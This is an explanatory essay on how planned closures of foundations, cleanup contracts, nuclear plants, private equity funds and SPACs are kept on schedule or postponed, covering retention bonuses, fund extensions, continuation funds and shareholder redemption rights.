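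Mansson concluded that the current grantees were too optimistic. She is probably right, although the former grantees may differ from the current ones, because MAVA might have dropped weaker projects first and the former grantees probably had less time to prepare. MAVA responded by setting aside $50 million, about 12 percent of its last six-year budget, for work such as fundraising help and training. By 2022, it wanted to provide no more than 30 percent of any grantee's money. Then the pandemic arrived and other donors delayed their decisions. MAVA gave emergency grants, even though they could make some organizations more dependent, because it judged that grantees had to survive 2020 before they could prepare for 2022.

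Perpetual foundations also abandon grantees, often with less warning, but when a foundation closes, all its funding ends at once and nobody is left to correct a mistake. In Atlantic Philanthropies' guide to limited life, the foundation's chief operating officer, David Sternlieb, observed that the more a funder achieves in a small field, the larger the gap it leaves when it closes.

### The Gates Foundation

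The Gates Foundation's planned closure is the largest of any foundation. When Bill and Melinda Gates started it in 2000, its charter called for it to close several decades after their deaths. In May 2025 Bill Gates, who named Feeney as one of his heroes, announced that it would close on December 31, 2045, and that he would give it virtually all his wealth. He expects it to spend more than $200 billion by then, twice what it gave away in its first 25 years.

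The Gates Foundation plans to spend roughly $10 billion a year until it closes by 2045. Its board approved a record $9 billion budget for 2026 and capped running costs at $1.25 billion a year, or about 14 percent of the budget (Beasley 2026, *One year after Bill Gates surprised with the choice to close his foundation by 2045*). Without the cap, these costs would have approached 18 percent by 2030. To meet the cap, the foundation will cut up to 500 of its 2,375 staff positions by 2030, some of which are vacant. Mark Suzman, its chief executive, said he hoped the number would be smaller.

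The foundation has therefore started to control its staffing much earlier than Atlantic, which cut jobs only after nearly a decade of growth. Suzman also keeps reminding people that 20 years is a long time, but Atlantic's staff had about 14 years to make their last grants and later felt that they had wasted some of that time.

A bigger difficulty is finding anyone to replace the Gates Foundation. Bill Gates wrote that no philanthropic organization can make up for rich countries' cuts to foreign aid, and that the world won't eradicate polio without American money. Deaths of children under five rose from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase this century. Atlantic could hand some of its work in Ireland to the government, but the Gates Foundation works mostly in much poorer countries, where governments may not be able to take over.

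### Who could still change the date

A foundation that spends its endowment in level payments still has most of it halfway through. On the 20-year plan with $1 billion at 5 percent, it has $620 million left after 10 years and $347 million after 15. At either point, its trustees could decide to spend only the returns and stay open forever, though with much smaller grants. A lack of money makes the closing date hard to change only in the last few years.

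Atlantic's board therefore had many chances to change its mind. It passed no formal resolution in 2002, so it would have had none to repeal. In a 2008 paper, LaMarche put the last commitments at the end of 2017, a year later than the foundation made them. But Feeney was alive throughout and wanted to see the money spent, and the trustees respected him so much that, as one said of the 1999 meeting, nobody was going to oppose it.

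MAVA's board had less freedom. The money came from dividends on Hoffmann's shares in Roche, the family's drug company, under an arrangement that would end in 2022. Hoffmann's heirs owned the shares, so the board would have needed their help to continue, and several had their own foundations. MAVA asked the authorities to let it broaden its purpose to suit the younger generation, which might have given the family a reason to keep it. The authorities refused, out of respect for the founder's original wishes. Mansson writes that the family might have closed MAVA anyway, but that the refusal settled the matter.

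Gates has already moved his foundation's closing date once, to an earlier one. He made that decision with advice from the board, and presumably they could also postpone the closing. He also still controls part of the $200 billion, because he has yet to give it to the foundation. He would be 90 at the end of 2045. If he dies before then, the board will have to decide whether to keep his promise, perhaps while malaria is still killing children and much of the endowment is unspent.

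## Paying staff to close their own organization

A board that keeps its promise to close an organization needs employees to pay the last grants, deal with the lawsuits and sort the records. These employees will lose their jobs when the organization closes, so they have a reason to leave before finishing if they get a good offer elsewhere, and to prolong the work if they don't.

### What a stay bonus has to be worth

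A stay bonus, or retention bonus, is a payment that an employee receives only if she stays until an agreed date. Suppose leaving a closing foundation six months early is worth $30,000 to an accountant, and she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the foundation will pay her bonus, *B*, if she stays. Staying is then worth 0.9 × *B* to her on average, so the bonus will keep her only if it is more than $30,000 / 0.9, or about $33,300. If she thought the chance was 50 percent, the bonus would have to be more than $60,000.

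Her doubts are reasonable, because it is hard to collect money from an employer that no longer exists. The foundation could reduce her doubts by publishing its terms early or giving the money to an outside trustee. A smaller bonus would then be enough.

The accountant gets this bonus for being there on the agreed date, even if the accounts are a mess. Paying it whenever the foundation closes wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a colleague earns $10,000 a month and expects to earn only $6,000 in his next job. Each month of delay brings him an extra $4,000, and he still gets the bonus at the end. To make him want to finish, the foundation would have to cut his bonus by more than $4,000 for each month of delay. But that would also give him a reason to say he has finished when he hasn't, so somebody else would have to check.

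The Resolution Trust Corporation avoided some of these problems with temporary appointments and guaranteed jobs at the FDIC, but few closing organizations have a permanent employer that can take on their staff.

### Atlantic's staffing plan

Atlantic Philanthropies had to design its own arrangements. Its old severance policy was confidential, and staff thought managers had applied it inconsistently. In April 2012 it presented a new one to all its offices by video, with a public formula and no special deals. As Atlantic Philanthropies describes them, the main terms were:

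- Severance pay rose with length of service, in three-year steps.
- Each employee got an individual leaving date, with at least six months' notice.
- Anyone who left within three months of that date still got full severance. People who left earlier got part of it.
- Senior managers got at least 12 months' severance, because research suggested that they take longer to find new jobs and are more likely to end up with lower pay.

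Together these terms worked much like a stay bonus that stopped applying three months before the end. Senior managers reasoned that by then the employee would have mostly finished the work or a colleague could take over the rest. An employee could leave ten weeks early for another job without losing any severance. The three-year steps made less sense as a way to get the work finished, since they gave someone just short of the next step a reason to stay that was unrelated to the foundation's needs.

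In 2013 the foundation's senior managers asked employees about their own plans, then worked out whom they would need and for how long. Some employees received a fixed leaving date, and others received an "employed through" date, which the foundation might extend. Employees couldn't earn more by working slowly unless managers agreed to move their dates.

Some employees said they would rather have a fixed date than an extension, so that they could plan, according to Maria Pignataro Nielsen, who ran human resources. Managers had assumed that people would welcome an extension. Nielsen doesn't say how many preferred a fixed date, but those who did evidently valued certainty more than a few extra months of salary. They would also receive generous severance, so they had less to lose by leaving than most people would.

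The only significant resistance was to the final grantmaking plan. Several program officers seemed more worried about what would happen to their programs than about losing their jobs, and some disagreed with management over how long a program should continue. Severance pay does not reduce that kind of reluctance to close.

From 2014, departing staff could also apply for fellowships of up to a year at other organizations working in Atlantic's fields. Atlantic paid most or all of the cost, up to $200,000 for senior people. It excluded organizations that were candidates for its grants, since they might have felt obliged to accept a fellow. The first fellow, Atlantic's receptionist, went to a major human rights organization and was one of several fellows offered a permanent job at the end.

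The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Supporting Atlantic's Staff in its Final Phase* reports 49 fellowships at a cost of $6.7 million, or about $137,000 each. It puts the cost at less than 0.01 percent of the foundation's grantmaking, but $6.7 million is about 0.08 percent of the $8 billion it granted. The fellowships were not guaranteed, but they probably helped to keep staff, because an employee who expects to have work after the closing date has less reason to leave early for another job.

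Atlantic's staff fell from 124 in 2010 to 21.5 in March 2018. Managers grouped departures into two rounds a year, in June and December, so that people weren't constantly saying goodbye. They reviewed the plan every six months but could rarely predict staffing needs more than two years ahead. They had expected to need fewer people near the end, but closing the foundation created additional work.

Staff overwhelmingly called the severance plan generous and fair in a confidential survey two months after it came out, when most of them had yet to leave. The foundation credits the plan with helping it keep staff, which is plausible, but nobody knows how many would have stayed on ordinary terms.

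### A bonus the United Nations couldn't agree on

The UN's criminal tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia were temporary courts, supposed to finish all their work by 2010. In 2004 they had to freeze recruitment because member states failed to pay their contributions. Managers couldn't replace staff who left, including some in senior positions, and this put the schedule at risk.

| People who left | 2004 | 2005 | 2006, to September | Staff in September 2006 |
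|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia tribunal | 245 | 105 | 75 | 1,139 |
| Rwanda tribunal | 111 | 76 | 64 | 935 |

The figures come from *Financial and any other implications* (2006), a report by the United Nations committee that advises the General Assembly on budgets. The Assembly had asked the Secretary-General for ways to keep staff, and he proposed several measures, including a retention bonus. The committee asked him to analyze what the bonus would cost, the Assembly endorsed the request, and he presented his analysis in 2006.

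In November 2006 the committee agreed that the tribunals needed some incentive to keep key people. But it called the proposal "too broad" and worried that it would create a new entitlement that could set a precedent elsewhere in the UN. It also objected that the cost estimates were based on a staff survey rather than a plan showing which posts the tribunals would need and until when. At the Rwanda tribunal, the proposal assumed that up to 70 percent of general service staff, the grades below professional, would qualify. The committee asked for another report on whether the UN could adapt its existing rules on termination pay.

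The committee's criticism was reasonable, because a bonus for 70 percent of a group is a poor way to keep a few people who are hard to replace, and Atlantic's managers had the kind of staffing plan that the committee found missing at the tribunals. But the tribunals had been losing people for more than two years, and the committee itself expected the problem to get worse as closure approached. Atlantic's decision was also much easier, since it had no permanent staff elsewhere who might ask for the same terms.

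The committee credited the drop in departures to cheaper measures, such as two-year contracts in place of one-year ones, easier promotion and more training. These may well have helped, but some of the drop would probably have happened anyway, because 2004 was an unusually bad year. The Rwanda tribunal had 64 departures in nine months, or about 85 a year, a higher rate than in 2005.

In December 2008 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to offer tribunal staff contracts that matched the planned dates for cutting their posts. This gave them some of the certainty that Atlantic's staff had asked for, but no extra money for staying.

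### Do people stop working once they know?

Several Swedish researchers have found that productivity rises once employees know they will lose their jobs, a pattern they call the closedown effect. Even so, an employee who stays may do very little.

Between 2002 and 2007, the business economist Magnus Hansson studied ten manufacturing closures, eight in Sweden, one in Australia and one in the United States. The Swedish Research Council's *Productivity rises when companies are facing closure* (2008) summarizes his findings. Productivity fell just after the announcement, when people were angry and worried. It rose once negotiations were over and everyone knew the terms. Managers were busy with other things and supervised less closely, so workers reorganized their own jobs, and people with no formal authority became informal leaders. Hansson thinks companies should therefore allow more time for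 a closure, which would also give workers longer to find new jobs.

Bergman and Wigblad (1999) reported surprising productivity gains at four workplaces threatened with closure. They attributed the gains to the workers' own initiative and rejected the idea that management had frightened people into working harder.

In another closure, managers kept setting high targets throughout the 29 months it took. Häsänen, Hellgren and Hansson (2011), in *Goal setting and plant closure*, surveyed 151 employees there in February 2006 and again a year later, and concluded that the targets worked. They argue that employees gradually detached themselves from the company and chose new career goals to pursue after it closed, so that finishing the closure became a step toward those goals. If they are right, helping employees find their next job may also motivate them to finish the current one, besides making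 the closure easier on them.

Hansson used the factories' own production statistics, and at three of them he also interviewed people and listened to their conversations over coffee. These methods are good for explaining what happened at a particular plant, but they don't rule out more ordinary explanations. A factory that will soon close can skip training and long-term maintenance, and if its least productive workers leave first, output per worker will rise even though nobody is working harder. The result was also less uniform than the press summary of Hansson's thesis suggests. One paper in the thesis, *On closedowns* (2008), tested the effect in four closures where management gave workers little support and found it statistically significant in three.

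*The Effect of Announced Downsizing on Workplace Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov, 2016) had a stronger design and found the opposite. It followed a chain of 193 bakery shops that decided to sell or close 57 of its worst performers. The announcements came at different times, for reasons that apparently had little to do with how each shop was doing just then, so the study could separate the effect of the news from the shops' existing troubles. Sales fell by 21 percent after a closure announcement and by 6 percent after news of a sale. A later version, *Downsizing Announcements, Job Security Perceptions, and Worksite Performance* (2021), puts the falls at 26 and 7 percent. The falls were larger in shops where employees had felt secure, which fits the idea that workers were reacting to a broken promise.

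Sales aren't the same as productivity, and some customers may have found another bakery when they heard theirs was closing. Both sets of findings could still be true, since Hansson's factories also slumped before their workers knew what they would get. I would not rely on a productivity boost when planning a closure, but settling the terms quickly looks sensible either way.

### Paying to finish early at Rocky Flats

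The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium triggers for nuclear weapons for about 40 years. In 1995 the US Department of Energy hired Kaiser-Hill to clean it up, and in 2000 the two signed a second contract for all the remaining work. In 2001 the project was over budget and behind schedule, and nine-tenths of the 802 structures were still standing. Kaiser-Hill declared the cleanup complete on October 13, 2005, more than a year before the contract's target and more than three years before the date the company had thought likely in 2001.

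GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006) puts the total cost since 1995 at about $10 billion in 2005 dollars. This includes $7.7 billion for the two contracts, of which about $630 million went to Kaiser-Hill in fees, and an estimated $1.3 billion for pensions and future care of the site.

The 2000 contract made the fee depend mostly on cost and partly on the finishing date:

| Outcome under the 2000 contract | Incentive fee |
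|---|---|
| Finish between December 16, 2006 and March 31, 2007, for $4.0 to $4.2 billion | $340 million |
| Finish late and over budget | As little as $130 million |
| Finish early and under budget | Up to $460 million, later $560 million |
| What Kaiser-Hill earned | $510 million |

DOE raised the maximum fee in 2003 because Kaiser-Hill was confident of earning $460 million and had stopped trying to finish faster or more cheaply. The company then cut costs by another $129 million and earned another $49 million. If the higher maximum caused those savings, it saved the government about $80 million after the extra fee.

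Kaiser-Hill had promised in its original bid to share 20 percent of its profits with employees. It gave them about $100 million of its incentive fee, and DOE added $30 million. Salaried staff received bonuses based on their own performance and the project's final cost. Hourly workers negotiated theirs through their unions, mostly for keeping to the schedule. Workers received a small part of their bonuses immediately and the rest when the cleanup ended. The final amount depended on how cheaply and quickly that happened, according to DOE's *Rocky Flats Closure Legacy* (2006), the department's own history of the project. Unlike an ordinary stay bonus, this arrangement gave people who were working themselves out of a job a reason to finish quickly.

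Officials from DOE, the regulators and the company gave GAO four explanations for the early finish:

1. **Better methods.** Workers found that they could wipe down contaminated equipment with a chemical solution and ship it whole, without cutting it up first.
2. **Faster approval.** Regulators worked alongside the cleanup crews and sometimes approved documents on the day they arrived.
3. **A convenient site.** The climate is dry, the plutonium clung to the soil instead of dissolving, and thick concrete floors had contained many of the leaks.
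4. **Money.** The company and its workers stood to gain from finishing early and cheaply.

These overlap, since workers had more reason to look for better methods when they would share the savings. The contractor also relied on receiving about $657 million in funding every year. GAO doubted that incentive fees would work as well elsewhere. About half of the 27 such contracts it had examined at the Department of Defense had exceeded the target price or looked likely to.

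Rocky Flats also had badly chosen incentives. Under the 1995 contract, DOE offered a fee for removing some old trailers from the site, and Kaiser-Hill moved them to a storage lot next door. The company also disposed of every known waste chemical in a building, but found one more just before the deadline and got no credit. DOE started with more than 60 such targets, cut them to fewer than 15, and then, in the 2000 contract, paid for closing the whole site.

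Paying for speed could also have encouraged dangerous work. Early in the 2000 contract, DOE worried about the number of safety violations, but the record then improved. By the end of 2004, there were 0.9 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers, down from 7.6 in July 1995 and below the construction industry's average of 6.4.

GAO was more concerned about the evidence that the site was clean. It came largely from data collected by Kaiser-Hill, which earned more by finishing sooner. GAO thought the company's quality controls looked robust, but DOE never did the independent assessments of them that the cleanup agreement required. DOE also dropped part of a planned check on the company's radiation scans. Officials said the check wouldn't have added enough information, but had no documents to support that decision. Colorado's regulators replied that their own water and building samples had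 confirmed the company's results. GAO found no false data, so the cleanup may well have been as good as Kaiser-Hill claimed. But DOE had skipped independent checks, which are most needed when a contract rewards speed.

Kaiser-Hill's two parent companies had little reason to keep it going. They had created it in 1994 to bid for this site, and they could take their profits and move on. The local economy didn't depend on the site for jobs, so there was no large-scale opposition in the community.

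### Staff who stayed for a closure that didn't happen

Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear plant, is an important employer in San Luis Obispo County. Its owner, the utility PG&E, asked to close it because it was no longer economic. In January 2018 the CPUC, the state's utilities regulator, approved closing one reactor in 2024 and the other in 2025.

A nuclear plant needs skilled operators until its last day. PG&E's lawyer, William Manheim, told the regulator that many of the most experienced employees could retire immediately without financial penalty. New Times, a local newspaper, reported that the company could cope with losing 14 percent of its skilled workers, but that losing more would be a serious challenge. PG&E wanted to pay employees an extra 25 percent of their salary each year to stay.

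The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed $211.3 million of the roughly $352 million needed for the full program, enough for 15 percent retention bonuses. The workers' union, IBEW 1245, called the decision disappointing in *CPUC Revised Proposed Decision on the PG&E Joint Proposal* (2018). California's legislature then overruled the commission with a law, now *Public Utilities Code section 712.7*, that ordered it to approve the full amount.

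In 2022 Governor Gavin Newsom and the legislature made a last-minute deal to keep the plant open, to ease the state's transition to green power. The first reactor had been due to start shutting down in November 2024. That December the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved $722.6 million in charges to customers for continued operation, according to the Los Angeles Times article *CPUC approves $723 million in ratepayer costs* (2024). It approved another $382.2 million for 2026 in its *Decision on Pacific Gas and Electric Company’s Revenue Requirement* (2025). The federal government has since renewed the plant's license, and PG&E expects it to run through 2030.

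The retention program continued too. A law quoted in testimony filed with the CPUC requires the regulator to fund it until both reactors stop, and the testimony proposes keeping the annual payment at 25 percent of base pay. At that rate, an employee on $120,000 would get another $30,000 for each extra year the plant stays open. The state first approved the payments to get the plant safely to its closing date, but they now give staff a reason to want that date moved again. According to the CPUC, one group that challenged the 2024 decision argued that the regulator should have excluded some costs, including retention pay.

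Paying employees to stay made it easier for the governor and legislature to change their minds and postpone the closure, although the bonuses didn't cause the postponement and the employees had no power to order it. Running a reactor safely until it closes takes much the same people as running it for another five years, and the state could hardly have kept the plant open if its experienced operators had left after 2018.

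## Investment funds with an end date, and how it gets extended

A private equity fund usually pays its manager a fee for every year it stays open, so the manager gains from a later closing date, much as the staff at Diablo Canyon did. Unlike the staff, the manager often has the power to postpone the closing.

Private equity funds buy companies, or stakes in them, and try to sell them at a profit. Most of these companies don't trade on a stock exchange, so until a sale the fund can only report its manager's estimate of their value. An end date forces the manager to sell and pay out the money. Investors can then judge the fund by the cash they received and decide whether to invest with the manager again. Institutional Investor's *More Than $1 Trillion Is Stuck in ‘Zombie’ Private Equity Funds* reports that of 2,314 managers who raised a fund in 2015, 548 never raised another and 389 raised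 only one more.

### The usual terms

The fund is a partnership whose manager, the general partner, makes the decisions. The limited partners, such as pension funds, promise money at the start and normally can't withdraw it. In the law firm Goodwin's database of fund terms, 56 percent of private equity funds and 72 percent of venture capital funds, which back young companies, have a ten-year term, according to its *What Is the Typical Life Cycle of a Closed-End Fund?* The manager typically spends about five years investing and five selling the investments, according to *Private Equity* (2017), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog.

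Most partnership agreements allow two one-year extensions if some companies remain unsold after ten years, and some allow three. Goodwin's *Extending Fund Lifespans* (2024) found that the manager can approve the first extension alone in 63 percent of funds. The second most often needs approval from a committee of investors, and the third from the investors as a whole. Any further extension requires amending the partnership agreement, which usually takes the consent of investors holding 75 percent of the commitments.

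The Institutional Limited Partners Association (ILPA), which represents investors, recommends stricter terms. It recommends no more than two extensions, each approved first by the committee and then by a supermajority of investors. It also recommends that fees stop when the original term ends, unless investors agree to pay a fee to get the last assets sold. Most funds don't meet this standard even for their first extension.

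Once the extensions run out, the manager has to wind the fund down by selling what is left and distributing the money. Goodwin notes that this usually takes a fund past both its term and its permitted extensions.

### What another year is worth

A manager that charges a 1.5 percent fee on $500 million still invested earns $7.5 million for each extra year. The manager may also be hoping for carried interest, a share of the profits that it typically earns only after investors get their money back plus a minimum return. If selling today would leave the fund below that level, the manager would get no carried interest, but if it waits, one lucky year might earn it millions. Finbarr O'Connor, whose firm Treo manages the remains of old funds, told Institutional Investor that this stops a lot of managers from selling old companies.

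Investors can also have a good reason to wait. Suppose the market is poor, and the fund could get only $425 million today for companies it values at $500 million. If investors took the cash and earned 8 percent elsewhere, they would have $459 million in a year. If they waited, they would also pay the $7.5 million fee, so for waiting to match that, the companies would have to sell for at least $466.5 million, about 10 percent more than today's price. Investors who expect a bigger recovery would do better to agree to an extension.

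The manager collects its fee whether or not prices recover, so it might favor waiting even if it expected them to rise by only 2 percent. A planned ending is likely to hold if the people who can postpone it have little to gain by doing so, but fund managers have a lot to gain. The main restraint is that a manager who annoys investors may struggle to raise its next fund, which matters much less to a manager who doesn't expect to raise one.

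Long waits have usually disappointed investors. *The Evolution of Private Equity Fund Value*, which examines 1,400 buyout and venture funds, finds that returns typically decline once a fund is seven or eight years old, though they vary widely. (Buyout funds buy whole companies or controlling stakes, usually with borrowed money.) In *Private Equity Drought* (2026), Meketa accepts that many businesses benefit from a patient owner, but argues that involuntary delay often lowers annual returns because the largest gains tend to come early. In Axios' *Private equity's tail risk* (2025), the firm Upwelling went further, saying that even US Treasuries were returning more than many buyout funds do after year ten.

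These results may exaggerate the cost of delay. If managers sell their best companies first, an old fund mostly holds the ones nobody wanted, and selling them earlier might also have gone badly.

### How long funds really last

*Night of the Living Fund* (2025), by the financial data company MSCI, finds from 15 years of data that the average buyout fund liquidates after about 12 years and the average venture fund after about 15. MSCI counts a fund as liquidated when its remaining value falls below 5 percent of what investors committed, so some of these funds may still have held a company or two. Buyout funds therefore overrun a ten-year term by roughly the two years their agreements allow, and venture funds by about five.

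Other figures are similar. Private Funds CFO's *Average GPs managing teenage funds* reports a median lifespan of 13.2 years. In the survey on the DealLawyers.com blog, 66 percent of managers said their latest fund had taken 11 to 14 years to wind up completely.

Investors get much of their money back sooner. Keck and Larsson of the investment firm StepStone studied 332 funds that had sold all their holdings and found that invested money came back in less than five years on average. Their sample leaves out funds that still hold companies, and those funds probably include the slowest.

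According to MSCI, the median buyout fund aged 11 to 12 still holds assets worth close to 25 percent of the money investors committed, up from the low to mid-teens between 2016 and 2021. Funds returned only 12 percent of their asset value to investors in 2025, just over half the 20-year average, according to MSCI's *The distribution drought in private equity persists* (2026).

Estimates of how much money is stuck depend on which funds one counts:

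- US private equity funds at least ten years old held a record $348.5 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Currency's *Private equity assets stuck in zombie funds are at a record high*. That was 3.5 times as much as in 2015.
- Treo puts the worldwide figure at about $1.2 trillion, or 12 percent of private equity assets, in funds more than ten years old that have stopped investing. Treo earns its living from such funds, so it has an interest in a large number.
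- PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Global Private Market Fundraising Report* (2026) counts almost $5 trillion in private funds of all kinds that are seven or more years old. That is 39 percent of all the value in private funds, slightly less than the 41 percent of a decade earlier.

The last figure suggests that much of the growth came from the industry getting bigger, though many seven-year-old funds are still well within their terms.

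### Continuation funds

A manager who wants to keep a company past the fund's end date can sell it to another fund that it also runs, called a continuation fund. ILPA's *Updated Continuation Vehicle (CV) Guidance and Open Public Comment Period* (2026) includes a recommended timeline, which goes roughly like this:

1. The manager compares ways of selling the company, hires an adviser and explains its plan to the investors' committee.
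2. Outside investors bid. The manager picks one or more to lead the deal and negotiates the price and terms with them.
3. An independent adviser gives an opinion on the price, and the committee decides whether to accept the manager's conflict of interest.
4. Each investor in the old fund chooses to take cash or to roll its stake over into the new fund.
5. The sale closes, and the manager goes on running the company under a new agreement.

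The old fund may then close on time, while the manager keeps the company in a new fund with a new end date. A manager can do this more than once. In 2025 Accel-KKR put isolved, a software company it had backed since 2011, into a second continuation fund worth $1.9 billion, according to Mayer Brown's *Building a Defensible Process* (2026).

Investment Week's *Managers split on the opportunities continuation funds offer investors* (2026) reports that these deals passed $100 billion in 2025, up more than 40 percent in a year, and now make up about 9 percent of the value of private market exits. But O'Connor estimates that only the top 10 percent of companies in older funds are strong enough to attract buyers this way.

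Setting the price is difficult because the manager acts for both the sellers and the buyers. Mayer Brown explains that a low price leaves more room for profit in the new fund, where the manager will earn another share. A high price, however, can increase what the manager earns from the old fund. A bidder may also promise to invest in the manager's next fund, which benefits the manager but not the investors who are selling.

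*SEC probes private equity continuation vehicles amid surge in deals* (Almazora, 2026) cites research by the consulting firm Mercer on about 150 manager-led deals between 2021 and 2025. Some 59 percent closed below the assets' reported value, 40 percent at it and 1 percent above it, with an average discount of about 8 percent. Almazora presents this as a sign of discipline, but I don't think it is strong evidence of it, because the reported value is the manager's own estimate. A discount could mean that investors sold too cheaply or that the manager had valued the company too highly. In an ILPA survey with 60 responses, 41 percent of investors were unsatisfied with the cash prices they were offered and 29 percent were satisfied.

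In 2024 a US appeals court threw out a rule that would have required an independent opinion on the price. Under ILPA's draft guidance, open for comment until August 2026, managers would show that a continuation fund is the best available option, disclose the final bids without naming the bidders, and give investors at least 30 business days to choose, up from 20. Investors who roll over should end up no worse off. The guidance has no legal force, and a manager could depart from it by explaining why.

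The best-known dispute concerns Ascent Resources, an American natural gas company. The Houston firm EMG held stakes in Ascent through two funds it had raised in 2011 and 2014, and Abu Dhabi Investment Council had invested in both, according to Axios' *Lawsuit highlights private equity's CV conflict* (2025). In late 2025 the council asked a Delaware court to stop EMG from selling a stake in Ascent to a continuation fund. As Mayer Brown summarizes the complaint, EMG told the investors' committee that a stock market listing or merger was not viable, while telling prospective buyers about the profit a listing might bring. Committee members allegedly got about 20 minutes for questions, and only three of the 43 voted in favor, while most abstained.

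Energy & Minerals Group (EMG) had taken many of the usual precautions. *Emergency Challenge to Continuation Fund Deal Lands in Delaware Court* (Landa, Ahern and Cai) notes that EMG hired an adviser to run a competitive process, obtained an opinion that the price was fair, and offered investors both cash and a rollover. The two sides agreed to delay the sale until at least late February 2026 and go to arbitration. On March 25, EMG announced that it had closed the continuation fund with $1.5 billion, without mentioning the dispute (Energy & Minerals Group, 2026). Almazora reports that by June the Securities and Exchange Commission's enforcement staff were investigating continuation funds more generally.

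### Listed funds and blank-check companies

A listed closed-end fund has a fixed number of shares, which investors can sell to each other but generally can't sell back to the fund. The shares often trade for less than the value of the assets behind them. If the fund has a fixed term, shareholders can expect to receive that full value at the end, so the discount tends to shrink as the date approaches. Some American term funds let the board make the fund permanent, but only if the fund first offers to buy out every shareholder at full asset value and enough money remains in it afterwards.

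Many British investment trusts, which are also listed closed-end funds, hold a continuation vote every few years instead. If a majority votes against continuing, the board has to propose a liquidation or some other change. If a majority votes to continue, shareholders who wanted to leave may have to sell at a discount, unless the board also offers to buy their shares. (Activist investors sometimes buy in cheaply and campaign for a liquidation.)

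A blank-check company, or SPAC, sells shares to the public, usually at $10 each, and puts the money in a trust while its founders look for a private company to merge with. If they don't complete a merger by the deadline, the SPAC must liquidate and return the money. Skadden's *De-SPAC Transaction Trends in 2023* (2023) counts 50 liquidations in the first three months of that year.

The founders, known as sponsors, lose their investment if there is no merger, so they often ask shareholders to extend the deadline. Shareholders vote on the extension and can also redeem their shares for their part of the trust in cash. A SPAC that traded as FACA told shareholders in a proxy statement that they could redeem if the extension passed, whether they voted for it, against it or not at all.

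### Voting and withdrawing

Suppose a SPAC has $200 million in its trust, holders of 90 percent of the shares vote for a one-year extension, and holders of 60 percent redeem. The sponsor gets the extra year but keeps only $80 million in the trust, whereas it would keep all $200 million if shareholders could vote but not redeem.

One small shareholder's vote almost never changes the result, so she has little reason to study the question. She can get her money back by redeeming her shares, whatever the others do. The majority may also have interests that she doesn't share. Many of a SPAC's first investors hold warrants, which let them buy shares later at a set price and become worthless if the SPAC liquidates. These investors do best by voting for a merger and redeeming their shares.

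*Redeeming SPACs* (Rodrigues and Stegemoller, 2023) found that shareholders in SPACs from the 2010s never voted down a proposed merger, yet redeemed 54.2 percent of the shares on average. The votes alone therefore made the deals look more popular with shareholders than they were. Average redemptions then rose to more than 80 percent for mergers in 2022, according to Skadden, and to nearly 92 percent for those in 2023, according to *Prime Number Acquisition I Corp. (PNAC) Shareholders Approve Noco-Noco Deal* (Clayton, 2023), written that August.

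These averages come from completed mergers, and the evidence on extensions is thinner. Loeb & Loeb's *Are SPAC Extension Terms Improving* (2023) reports from the law firm's own experience that sponsors had to add significant cash to the trust or give up many of their own shares to get more time, and many investors still redeemed. By August 2023, more SPACs were keeping a significant part of their money while their sponsors paid little or nothing, which the firm linked to higher interest rates. Greencity Acquisition Corp.'s 2022 extension also cost little. Holders redeemed only 2 percent of the shares, and the trust received an extra three cents per share, according to Boardroom Alpha.

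The right to redeem shares protects the holders who use it, but it doesn't necessarily end the SPAC. In early SPACs, a merger failed if holders redeemed more than a set share, typically 20 percent. Sponsors later dropped this limit and brought in private investors to replace the redeemed money. Rodrigues and Stegemoller found that SPACs with more redemptions performed worse after merging, so the shareholders who stayed often lost much of their investment. They propose canceling any merger if holders redeem more than half the shares. A similar rule for extensions would make a SPAC liquidate if the holders of most shares chose to redeem.

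Private equity funds can't easily copy this, because a SPAC's trust holds cash or something close to it, while a private equity fund holds whole companies. If one investor could demand its share at any time, the manager might have to sell a company in a hurry, at the other investors' expense. A continuation fund avoids this problem by having an outside buyer pay the investors who want to leave. But those investors have to accept a price that the manager helped to set, while a SPAC shareholder knows she will get about $10 a share.

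## Shareholders who force a liquidation

A SPAC shareholder can take their money out even if all the others vote to carry on. In an ordinary company or a listed closed-end fund, shareholders who want the assets behind their shares usually need the managers' agreement or enough votes to overrule them.

### Why managers keep the money

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, explained why managers are often unwilling to return cash to shareholders. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying for every project that should earn more than its cost of capital, roughly what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Shareholders would be better off receiving this cash. But paying it out leaves managers with less to control, and if they need money later they have to ask investors, who will examine their plans. Managers' pay also tends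 to rise with sales, and a company that rewards middle managers with promotions has to keep growing to create new positions.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, then consumption fell, and the industry had too much capacity and a lot of cash. The ten largest companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. They kept exploring, although by most estimates the industry found no more than 90 cents of value for each dollar it spent. They also bought businesses they didn't understand. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker.

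Jensen's remedy was debt. Managers who promise a higher dividend can cut it later, but if they stop paying interest, the lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court. A company that borrows heavily and gives the money to its shareholders has therefore committed itself to paying out its future cash, much as a foundation does when it signs binding grants.

Most of his evidence concerns companies that shrank or merged rather than closed. He relied heavily on rises in share prices after takeovers and restructurings, and he accepted that about a dozen theories help to explain takeovers. *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment* (Lambrecht and Myers, 2005) applied similar reasoning to closure. In its model of a declining industry, managers of a company with no debt and no threat of takeover always close it too late, because the money released by closure belongs to the shareholders.

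### What a liquidation is worth, and to whom

A closed-end fund with 10 million shares might hold assets worth $100 a share while the shares trade at $85. If the fund sells everything at a cost of $2 a share, shareholders get $98, about 15 percent more than the market price, for a total gain of $130 million.

If the manager charges 1 percent a year, it permanently loses $10 million in annual revenue. At a discount rate of 8 percent, that revenue is worth $125 million before the cost of earning it, which is nearly as much as all the shareholders combined have at stake.

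An investor with 100 shares would gain $1,300 from a liquidation, which is too little to pay for a campaign to force one. A hedge fund with 5 percent of the shares would gain $6.5 million, which might be enough, even though the other shareholders would get 95 percent of the benefit without paying anything. A fund is therefore fairly safe from forced liquidation until someone builds up a large stake in it.

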